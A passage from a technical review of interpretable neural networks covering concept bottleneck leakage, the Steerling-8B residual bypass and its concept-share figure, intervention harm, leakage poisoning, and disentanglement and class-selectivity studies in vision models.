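Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried to measure the bypass's contribution in a much larger system. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, which a final layer uses to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) replaced $h$ with a sum $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$, where $\hat{k}$ combines named concepts, which have labels in the training data, and $\hat{u}$ combines concepts that the model discovers for itself. The final layer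 received only this sum, so every prediction had to pass through one or both kinds of concept.

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, adds a bypass, the residual $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, to about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. The named-concept part $\hat{k}$, the discovered-concept part $\hat{u}$ and the residual add up to $h$ exactly, so in normal use the final layer receives the same vector as it would without the concepts. Training limits the bypass with a loss that makes the discovered concepts capture what the named ones miss, and with dropout on the residual.

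Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains why the design kept the residual. In a smaller test model, removing it made text prediction worse throughout training and lowered accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. Ismail and colleagues had found only a small gap between their models and ordinary ones. One possible reason the results differ is that the later design compressed the discovered concepts to save memory. In a separate test, this compression lowered the concepts' share of the prediction from about 90% to 80%. Capability did not fall, because the residual supplied more of the prediction.

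### What the 84% figure measures

The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts. The later technical report gives 87.6% for the model after its final stage of base training. Because the last layer is linear, the score of a token $y$ is a sum of three terms, and the share is

$$\frac{|\hat{k}^{\top}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{\top}W_y|}{|\hat{k}^{\top}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{\top}W_y| + |\varepsilon^{\top}W_y|}$$

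where $W_y$ holds the final layer's weights for that token. Guide Labs averages this over predictions on text that the model didn't see in training.

The figure counts both named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure the share that passes through named concepts alone. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode. People can evidently understand some discovered concepts, but only by examining them after training.

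A large share also doesn't mean that the concepts settle which token wins. Suppose two words compete to come next:

| Contribution to the score | "Paris" | "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 |
| Discovered concepts | 7 | 7 |
| Residual | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |
| Share from concepts | 90% | 100% |

In this invented case, the concepts supply at least 90% of each score but favour neither word, so the residual alone makes "Paris" win. Named concepts supply only 20% of the score for "Paris". Nothing suggests that this case is typical of Steerling, but a reader couldn't use the published share to tell it from one in which the concepts decide which word wins.

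Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the model can do these tasks without its bypass. The test is still weaker than an SIS, because benchmark accuracy can stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Guide Labs also found that the concepts' share of the prediction rises with training compute. Extrapolating from small models predicted a share of 91.9% for Steerling. The actual share was somewhat lower, at 87.6%, but the bypass still contributed much less than the concepts in this larger model.

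A high share doesn't automatically make the model controllable. The release post argues that it does, because editing a concept then changes the model's behavior. But the technical report shows that at the end of the main training run, the model didn't respond reliably to steering even though the concepts' share was 85%. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active when researchers injected their directions into the network, at any strength. Further training that included such injections raised the average score for expressing the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

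All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, but the model's weights are public, so outsiders can repeat them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that training a model to look interpretable could produce concepts with no causal effect on its decisions. The commenter argued this without testing it, and part of the concern doesn't fit the architecture, because each concept's contribution is a term in the score and removing it changes the score. The concern is more convincing for the concepts' names, which may not describe everything the concepts contribute.

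### Concepts that carry more than their names

A model can have an SIS of 100% and still use much information that its concept labels don't contain. Any bottleneck without a bypass scores 100% by definition, including the soft one that reached 91% on the clothing task. Debot and Marra state that their measure assumes the concepts don't leak, so they rounded the concept values. The SIS therefore complements a leakage score, which can't detect information that goes through a bypass.

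The same problem makes one of CREAM's results hard to interpret. When Kalampalikis and colleagues removed about 90% of the bird concepts, the CCI stayed above 0.5 with strong dropout. The remaining concepts may have been very informative. But they were also soft and jointly trained, and each connected to every species, so the restriction that had prevented leakage on the clothing task was absent. Some of the contribution that the CCI attributes to the concepts may therefore come from information hidden in their values.

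Guide Labs acknowledges the risk in its own model, giving the example of a "sports" concept whose value also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" to the next word would be exactly right, but a reader would not know that part of it came from gender.

To reduce this risk, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's concept predictions with the true labels during training. It also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the words each concept promotes match the concept's name. In a small test model, the average rating was about 3.7 when true labels were used half the time throughout training, and about 2.6 when they were phased out. For Steerling, Guide Labs phased them out only in the last stage of base training, and the average was still 3.77. But the rating depends only on the fixed direction that a concept adds to the vector, so the "sports" concept could score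 well even if its strength varied with the gender of the person in the text.

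## Intervention tests and the dispute over harmless leakage

In an intervention test, a researcher corrects a value in the bottleneck, runs the task head again and checks whether the answer improves. For example, if the value is "no bone spurs" for an x-ray that shows one, the researcher replaces it with the true value. Koh and colleagues did this with their knee models, using values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the root mean square error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

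As with the bird models, corrections helped the independent model most, because its head had trained on true values. A linear head gained less from corrections than a small network did, although the two were about equally accurate without them. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

### Use and exclusive use

If correcting a concept improves the answer, the head uses that concept, but it may also use other information. Testing whether it uses only the concepts requires holding them fixed and changing something else, as the Sidechannel Independence Score does by changing the bypass.

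*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It compares models after correct interventions and after deliberately wrong ones. Models in which each concept's evidence was concentrated in the right part of the network improved more when given correct values and worsened more when given wrong ones. The paper calls this responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measure of leakage.

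A bad response to intervention doesn't prove leakage either. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a test on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. The cause was the common practice of entering 0 for any concept that isn't visible. If a black tern's wings are hidden, the head receives the same value for "black wings" as it would for a bird that doesn't have black wings.

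Leakage can also cause harm, because correcting a soft unit overwrites any other information it carried. The soft clothing classifier of Kalampalikis and colleagues was 31 points more accurate than its concept labels allow. Setting all eight concepts to fixed values for yes and no would leave the head with only six possible inputs and remove that advantage. Almudévar and colleagues object to the fixed values themselves, because no single number correctly represents "yes" when a unit carries more than its concept.

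### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail, but argues that designers should allow some leakage and control where it goes instead of trying to eliminate it. Labelling every relevant concept is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which ones a future task will need. Software can generate concept lists, but models built on them still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. User studies also suggest that people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability.

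The proposal divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. With $R$ for all the residuals together, leakage is benign if it is sufficient and localised. Sufficiency means

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

so the residuals contain all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the concept labels. Localisation means

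$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $-i$ stands for every concept except $i$. The right-hand side is what the true label of concept $i$ adds for somebody who knows all the other labels. The left-hand side is what the correctable part adds for a head that already has the residual and the other concepts. If the residual held a copy of "hooked beak", the correctable part would add almost nothing, and the condition would fail.

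The imagined clothing model with perfect concepts and a bypass that sends a number from 1 to 3 satisfies both conditions exactly. The number supplies the missing 0.95 bits and carries no information about the concepts. It also determines four in ten answers, so leakage can be benign in this sense even when much of the decision happens outside the named concepts.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

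$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This is the average task loss when every concept is set to its true value. Computing it takes one extra pass through the head, and it lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

The link to sufficiency is short. After a full correction, the head has the true concepts and the residuals. If it can represent the right probabilities, the lowest loss it can reach is

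$$H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

The data fix $H(Y \mid C)$, so the encoder can lower $L_{\text{int}}$ only by making the residuals carry more of the information about $Y$ that the concepts leave out.

Localisation has no comparable guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training with $L_{\text{int}}$, the head is given the true value of "hooked beak". Using that value is simpler than making the encoder work out the beak's shape again and store it elsewhere. But a bypass that determined the answer without the concepts would also bring $L_{\text{int}}$ to zero, so the argument depends on which solution training favours.

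An older method with a similar effect is used to train concept embedding models. It randomly replaces some of the predicted concepts, typically a quarter, with true labels. Independent training is the extreme case, since it replaces all of them.

### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free units

In the main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts and gave a model 500 unlabelled units alongside them. This model was compared with an independently trained model that had no such bypass, which the paper treats as non-leaky.

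| Model | Species accuracy | Concept ROC-AUC | Top-five weights shared with a non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-leaky | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (a second training run) |
| 500 free units, with $L_{\text{int}}$ | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| 500 free units, without $L_{\text{int}}$ | – | – | 2.01 |

ROC-AUC is the same ranking measure as the AUC in the majority-vote experiment. The last column shows how many units two models share among the five with the largest weights for each species. With $L_{\text{int}}$, the leaky model matched a non-leaky one about as closely as two non-leaky models matched each other.

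The leaky model also gained more from corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the non-leaky model with every concept corrected, which is good evidence that it used information missing from the labels. The same design trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ did not improve when corrected. With all 112 concepts, even the models trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ improved, though some only slightly. The pattern held on other datasets, including one with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 photographs of each. On that dataset, Espinosa Zarlenga also tried switching off the free units 75% of the time during training to stop them memorising examples.

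Most surprisingly, correcting neurons assigned to concepts improved the answers of a network trained without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 ordinary neurons and overwrote them with the true concept labels to compute $L_{\text{int}}$. The labels entered training through these overwritten values, but nothing directly trained the neurons to predict them. The interventions helped even though the neurons, without correction, predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%, well below the 93.65% of the model with a concept loss.

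The 26-point accuracy gap is weaker evidence for the need to leak than it first appears. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) built a 22-concept bird task in a similar way and found that a linear head given the true concept labels was 84.9% accurate. If the two tasks are similar, missing concepts explain at most about 15 points of the non-leaky model's shortfall. Most of the rest must come from its use of predicted concepts, which are sometimes wrong. The concept labels describe the species, so they include features that a particular photograph may not show. The bypass probably helped mainly by compensating for such errors.

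The argument works better for animal photographs with nine concepts, where a linear head with true labels reached only 76.2%, while several leaky models reached about 92%.

The overlap in weights has a different weakness, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose five concept units each add 1 to a species' score and 500 free units each add 0.05. The free units then contribute 25 points and the concept units 5, but no free unit appears in the top five. The overlap does suggest that both heads rank the concepts similarly. The Sidechannel Independence Score would measure more directly how much the decision depends on the free units.

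### Corrections that make the answer worse

A reply appeared in October 2026, with Espinosa Zarlenga among its authors. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define intervention harm as the change in average task loss when somebody corrects a set of concepts $S$ and the bypass stays fixed:

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$$

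Here $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the loss after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$ is the loss before it. A positive value means true information made the model worse.

Their Theorem 1 shows that sufficiency and localisation don't rule this out. For any positive tolerance and any increase in loss, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and misses sufficiency by less than the tolerance, but whose loss rises by more than that increase when somebody corrects its concept.

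A simpler case, invented here, shows how this kind of harm arises. The correct answer is the value of one yes-or-no concept $C$, and the head computes $\hat{C} + Z$, where $\hat{C}$ is the encoder's prediction of $C$ and $Z$ is the value in the bypass. The bypass holds the encoder's error, $Z = C - \hat{C}$, so the sum is always right. If $C$ is 1 but the encoder outputs 0, the bypass holds 1 and the answer is 1. If someone then corrects $\hat{C}$ to 1, the bypass still holds 1 and the answer becomes 2. If the encoder is wrong 10% of the time, correcting its errors raises the average squared error of the answer from 0 to 0.1.

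This illustration doesn't prove the theorem, because it misses localisation by 0.1 bits if the concept is true half the time. Verghese and colleagues avoid that by adding a property $U$ that the concept list omits. The answer is $C + bU$, where $b$ is greater than 1, and the bypass records only whether $\hat{C}$ and $U$ differ. The head infers $U$ by comparing the bypass with $\hat{C}$. This always gives the right $U$, so the answer is off by 1 whenever the encoder gets $C$ wrong. If somebody then corrects the concept, the bypass still records whether the old value differed from $U$, so the head infers the wrong $U$ and the error rises from 1 to $b$.

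With $b = 10$ and a concept that is wrong 1% of the time, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, although the bypass falls only 0.08 bits short of the one bit it should carry. The harm is $(b^2 - 1)p$, where $p$ is the concept's error rate, so it can grow without limit only if the answers cover an ever wider range. On a task with a fixed range, the average harm from this construction falls as concept errors become rarer, though the answer still gets worse each time a person fixes a real mistake.

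$L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise both of these models, because the harm is present once every concept is correct. It does not directly penalise harm that appears when only some concepts have been corrected. Suppose a model adds two handwritten digits and reads a pair of 4s as 3 and 5. The sum, 8, is right. Correcting only the 3 gives 9, which is wrong, and correcting the 5 as well gives 8 again. People who use a model with hundreds of concepts will rarely correct them all, so they will mostly see partly corrected states like this one.

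Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is one more concept. Training draws $S$ and $i$ at random. The penalty can change the head and the bypass but not the concept predictions, so the encoder can't reduce the penalty by distorting those predictions.

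They first tried this on artificial data with five known concepts, where they could check all 120 possible orders for correcting them. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harmful orders were more common when the missing concepts mattered more to the answer.

On the bird photographs, they trained models on 80 different lists of 50 attributes, each with a bypass of 32 units, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without a special training loss, correcting all 50 raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With $L_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the task loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction paths still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss cut this to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Less complete lists were again associated with more harm.

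The harmful states were common but mostly mild. A path counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than $10^{-8}$ at any point. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, the worst state found for each model raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, which corresponds to a relative drop of about 0.5% in the probability of the right species. The monotonic loss reduced this increase to 0.0004. Because the loss is averaged over photographs, larger changes for single photographs can cancel out.

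The benefit of corrections was just as small. With $L_{\text{int}}$, a person who supplied all 50 true values would have lowered the loss by only 0.0019. A head whose output didn't depend on its concepts at all would cause no harm on any path and would satisfy the monotonic loss perfectly, so an absence of harm is reassuring only if corrections also help. Every model in the study had a bypass, so the results don't show how often a strict bottleneck would pass through harmful states, though offsetting errors, like the two misread digits, can occur there too.

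### Leakage poisoning

Corrections are most useful when a model's inputs are unfamiliar, such as a grainy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Bottlenecks seemed well suited to such inputs when Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

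A bypass can bring the problem back by letting leaked information damage the answer however many concepts a person corrects. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) corrected concepts on photographs with specks of random noise. When they had corrected every concept, ordinary bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because each correction replaced a value with a constant. Concept embedding models stayed far less accurate on the noisy ones, because even a corrected concept passes on a vector that the network computed from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

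They propose a minimum standard for corrections. A model should end up at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. Their own design, MixCEM, usually met this standard on noisy images, and no other model they tested that could make up for missing concepts did so. It splits each vector into a fixed part and a part computed from the image:

$$v_i^{+}(x) = \bar{v}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\,r_i^{+}(x)$$

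The fixed part $\bar{v}_i^{+}$ is the same for every photograph, and $H(p_i)$ is the uncertainty about the concept in bits. The vector for "absent" has the same form. At a probability of 50%, the uncertainty is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At 99%, about 92% of it remains. MixCEM thus removes most of its leakage when its concept predictions are very uncertain. On noisy animal photographs with few concepts, this improved accuracy after corrections by up to about 48% over a concept embedding model.

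The switch responds to doubt about the concepts, so it should be less useful when the concepts are clear and something else has changed. For example, the bypass might stay almost fully on for a bird with plainly visible wings on an unfamiliar background. The results with shuffled backgrounds are compatible with this, since a model that relies on fixed vectors did better than MixCEM before any corrections when the concept list was complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that nobody can correct a concept that has become unrecognisable, and that MixCEM doesn't always regain its full accuracy on clean images when concepts are missing.

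### Letting a correction change the bypass

In the illustration with $\hat{C} + Z$, the correction did harm because the bypass stayed where it was. Marcou and colleagues address this with a model that treats the concept scores and the bypass scores as one multivariate Gaussian distribution, whose covariances describe how they vary together. With a single concept and a single bypass unit, a correction that moves the concept score from $\mu_c$ to $z_c$ also moves the expected bypass score:

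$$\mu_r \;\to\; \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{cr}}{\sigma_{cc}}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

Here $\sigma_{cr}$ is the covariance between the two scores and $\sigma_{cc}$ is the variance of the concept score. In the illustration, with a ratio of −1, raising the concept from 0 to 1 would lower the bypass value from 1 to 0, and the answer would stay correct.

The Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (Res-SCBM) adds a bypass to the stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) and links the concepts to each other in the same way. The table gives accuracies before any correction.

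| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head with true labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| SCBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

Correcting all the bird concepts raised the Res-SCBM's accuracy above 90%. When only a few concepts were corrected, which is the more realistic case, the Res-SCBM did better than the concept embedding model. Each of the 20 units in its bypass passes on only yes or no, but together they can carry 20 bits, far more than the 7.6 needed to identify a species.

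Updating the bypass was not enough to keep the model responsive to corrections. Marcou and colleagues also trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, and when they left it out and enlarged the bypass to 500 units, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy. They say a likely weakness is that the model may learn no covariance between concepts and bypass units for a single photograph, even when the two vary together across photographs. A correction would then leave the bypass almost unchanged.

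### Steering a model and accounting for its answer

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most claims that leakage makes models less interpretable can't be tested, because their proponents don't define interpretability. On the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to corrections and the weights of the head), the leaky bird model did about as well as the non-leaky one, or better. This is a fair criticism of those measures, but researchers can test for exclusive use. Benign leakage is meant to fail that test when concepts are missing, because sufficiency requires the residuals to carry whatever the concepts lack.

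Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a reader of the concept scores can't fully reconstruct how a leaky model reached its answer. The defence is that a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions either, and that partial explanations are still useful. This seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct one. A non-leaky model with 22 concepts can't explain everything that makes a bird a Savannah sparrow, but its own answer follows from those 22 values even when it is wrong. The leaky model is right more often, though its answers depend partly on 500 unnamed numbers.

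The two sides want different things from an interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga mainly wants a person to be able to steer it by supplying a concept and getting a better answer. Verghese and colleagues share that aim and want it to hold for every partial correction. Critics such as Almudévar and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues also care about steering, but they want the concepts to account for the answer, so they measure or penalise the extra information itself.

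Seeing the concepts behind a model's answer can help people even when they don't change them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 people, using independently trained models with six concepts each. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw the model's verdict, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. Letting participants change the concepts added no overall benefit in that study. Across both studies, this option helped when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people used it.

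In the email study, seeing the concepts helped participants most clearly when the model was wrong. Participants who could see the concepts but not change them judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the verdict. A reader who sees that the model missed the time pressure in an email has a reason to distrust its verdict. With a large bypass, the verdict could be wrong even if every listed concept was right, and the reader couldn't detect the error from the concepts.

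## Training studies that penalise or reward clean units in vision networks

Most of the networks described so far learned their concepts from labels. Researchers have also trained thousands of image networks with a loss term that makes units more or less clean without specifying what any unit should mean. By changing only the strength of that term, they can test whether clean units matter to a network.

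Some of these studies aim for disentanglement, where each unit tracks a single factor in the images, such as an object's size. Others change class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit favours one class over the rest.

### The β-VAE penalty

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. For each unit $j$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$. The decoder receives a noisy sample, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 1. The β-VAE, which dates from 2017, minimises

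$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the units' distributions and standard bell curves. A unit with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image adds nothing to the sum, but it also carries no information about the image. A precise unit with $\sigma_j^2 = 0.01$ and means that have a variance of 1 across images adds about 2.3 on average. With $\beta = 4$, that unit must lower the reconstruction error by more than 9.2 to reduce the total loss.

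A high $\beta$ therefore makes some units inactive and the reconstructed images worse, but each remaining unit is supposed to track one factor. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2021) describes the usual argument for this, that the most efficient code puts different factors on different units when capacity is scarce.

### Why images alone can't single out a clean code

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that nothing in the images guarantees this outcome. Suppose that size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently and both follow a standard bell curve. Now mix them:

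$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixed values are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images with the same frequencies as the original decoder. The images therefore fit both codes equally well, although in one code every unit depends on both size and brightness.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies whenever there are two or more independent factors. Infinitely many mixed codes then exist in which every unit depends on every factor, even for distributions whose shape a simple rotation would change. To favour the clean code, a method needs labels or built-in assumptions that fit the data. They point out that real images may have structure that makes good assumptions possible, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice.

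### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models. They combined each method with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random parts of training. Every model had the same architecture and ten units. The datasets contained simple images with known factors, such as the position and rotation of a white shape, so the researchers could score each code with six measures of disentanglement.

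On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a bad setting could often outscore one with a good setting because of the seed alone.

The researchers also found no way to identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the best setting on one dataset and using it on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed, which is only slightly better than chance. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures are not always consistent about which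 codes are disentangled.

Clean codes are supposed to make later tasks easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors and dividing their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio, even though recovering the factors is the task that should benefit most. But few of the models were well disentangled, and Locatello and colleagues caution that codes trained with labels might do better. Bonheme and Grzes cite work from 2019 in which disentangled codes did reduce the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning.

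A more recent result suggests that the benefit doesn't require one unit per factor. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) spreads each factor over many units in a structured way. After 100 training steps, its codes gave 80.0% accuracy on a visual reasoning task, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the definition of disentanglement shouldn't require factors to line up with single units. Separate directions are enough, because a linear readout can then recover each factor. This standard is sensible for a task head, which can use any direction, but it doesn't help a person who inspects one unit at a time.

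### Extra information that favours the clean code

Later work has found several ways around the theorem, each adding something the theorem leaves out. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors. If two images differ only in size, only one unit changes in the clean code, while both units change in the mixed code above. The pair therefore distinguishes the codes without size labels. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a thesis, explains that this method only requires knowing how many factors changed in each pair, not which ones.

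Other work replaces the pairs with assumptions about how factors affect an image. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives conditions under which the factors are identifiable even if they aren't statistically independent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that small changes to different factors alter the image in perpendicular directions.

A simple decoder shows how this can help. Suppose a small change in size alters the pixels by a vector of length 1, a small change in brightness alters them by a vector of length 3, and the two vectors are at right angles. In the mixed code, the units' effects on the image are the sum and the difference of these vectors, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The dot product of the two effects is $(1 - 9)/2 = -4$, so they are not at right angles and the assumption rules out the mixed code. If the size and brightness vectors had the same length,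 the dot product would be zero and the assumption would allow both codes.

These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, under which some such assumption is necessary. They do not establish whether the assumption holds for a given set of photographs, which would be hard to check without labels.

### Information in the units that the penalty switches off

A VAE encodes each input as a set of means, then adds noise to them to produce the samples that the decoder receives in training. People usually feed the means to later models. Locatello and colleagues found that as the penalty grew stronger, the sampled units generally became less correlated with each other, but the means became more correlated. A code could therefore pass a test on its samples while its means were correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

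The cause is mostly the units that the penalty has switched off, which Bonheme and Grzes call passive. Suppose an active unit has the value $a$, with a variance of 1, and a passive unit has the mean $0.02a$ and noise with a variance of 1. The means of the two units are perfectly correlated, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. In the samples, the noise is 50 times larger than the signal, so the correlation is only about 0.02. The passive unit's signal adds about 0.0002 to the loss before multiplication by $\beta$, so removing it would barely lower the loss. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves that, for normal distributions, the dependence between the means can be arbitrarily large while the dependence between the samples stays bounded.

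Bonheme and Grzes checked this on 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released. Active units were about equally clean in both versions of the code, and removing the passive units eliminated most of the difference between the versions. In a β-VAE trained on simple shapes, a classifier could predict the factors better than chance from the means of the passive units alone, and its accuracy rose with $\beta$. Part of the rise may be due to the larger number of passive units at high $\beta$. When the classifier used the noisy samples of the same units, it did no better than chance.

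Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, found that scaling affects whether a later model benefits from the information in passive units. When they trained classifiers on the raw means, accuracy levelled off once all the active units were included. When they first rescaled every unit to a similar range, accuracy kept rising as they added passive units, though the gains were small.

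The VAE doesn't compute with this leftover information, because its decoder received only the samples, in which noise masked it. The risk comes from training a new task head on the means while assuming that the switched-off units are empty. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing those units before training the head.

### GlanceNets

Marconato and colleagues used disentanglement to stop concept leakage. Their GlanceNet is a VAE in which one group of units learns labelled concepts and feeds a linear task head, while a second group only helps to rebuild the image. They compared it with ordinary bottlenecks on three datasets, each with five different shares of labelled images. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, GlanceNet's units matched the true factors more closely, and accuracy was similar. On the two synthetic datasets, labels for 1% of the images were enough for both designs to match the factors well.

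A separate step rejects unfamiliar images. In training, the model learns a typical point in the code for each class. It later rejects an image if the image's code is too far from all of these points or if the model reconstructs the image too poorly. The thresholds accept 95% of the training images.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on the odd-or-even task, with an encoder trained only on 4s and 5s. They measured leakage as $2\,|\text{accuracy} - 0.5|$, so guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%.

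| Model | Leakage, odd or even | Leakage, position of a shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | About 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | About 30% | 98% |
| Full GlanceNet | About 2% | Negligible |

In the second task, the label depended on a shape's position, which hardly varied in the encoder's training images. Disentanglement alone didn't reduce leakage in either task, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge.

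Much of the improvement from rejection comes from counting each rejection as a random answer. The full model rejected about 85% of the test digits. If it had answered the remaining 15% as well as the version without rejection did, its accuracy would have been about 52%, for a leakage of 4.5%. Refusing to answer is a reasonable response to an unfamiliar image, but it leaves the information in the units. It also doesn't reduce leakage on familiar inputs, such as those in the majority-vote experiment.

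*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) lists the need for a fair number of concept labels as one of the main drawbacks of GlanceNets.

### The class selectivity index

Class selectivity is simpler to measure because image classifiers already have class labels. Morcos and colleagues adapted the usual index from neuroscience in 2018. For each unit,

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

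where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for goldfish and 0.3 for everything else has an index of $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In these studies, a "unit" is the whole grid of values that one image filter produces, averaged over its locations.

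The index is a narrow measure of meaning, because it can be low even when a person could name exactly what a unit detects. A unit that detects fur perfectly might have a value of 1 for 100 furry classes and 0 for 100 others. Its top class averages 1 and the other 199 average 0.497, so its index is only 0.34. The index doesn't measure information either. A unit with the value $1 + s/10{,}000$ for class number $s$ would identify all 200 classes but have an index of about 0.005.

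### Raising and lowering selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, put the index into the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$$

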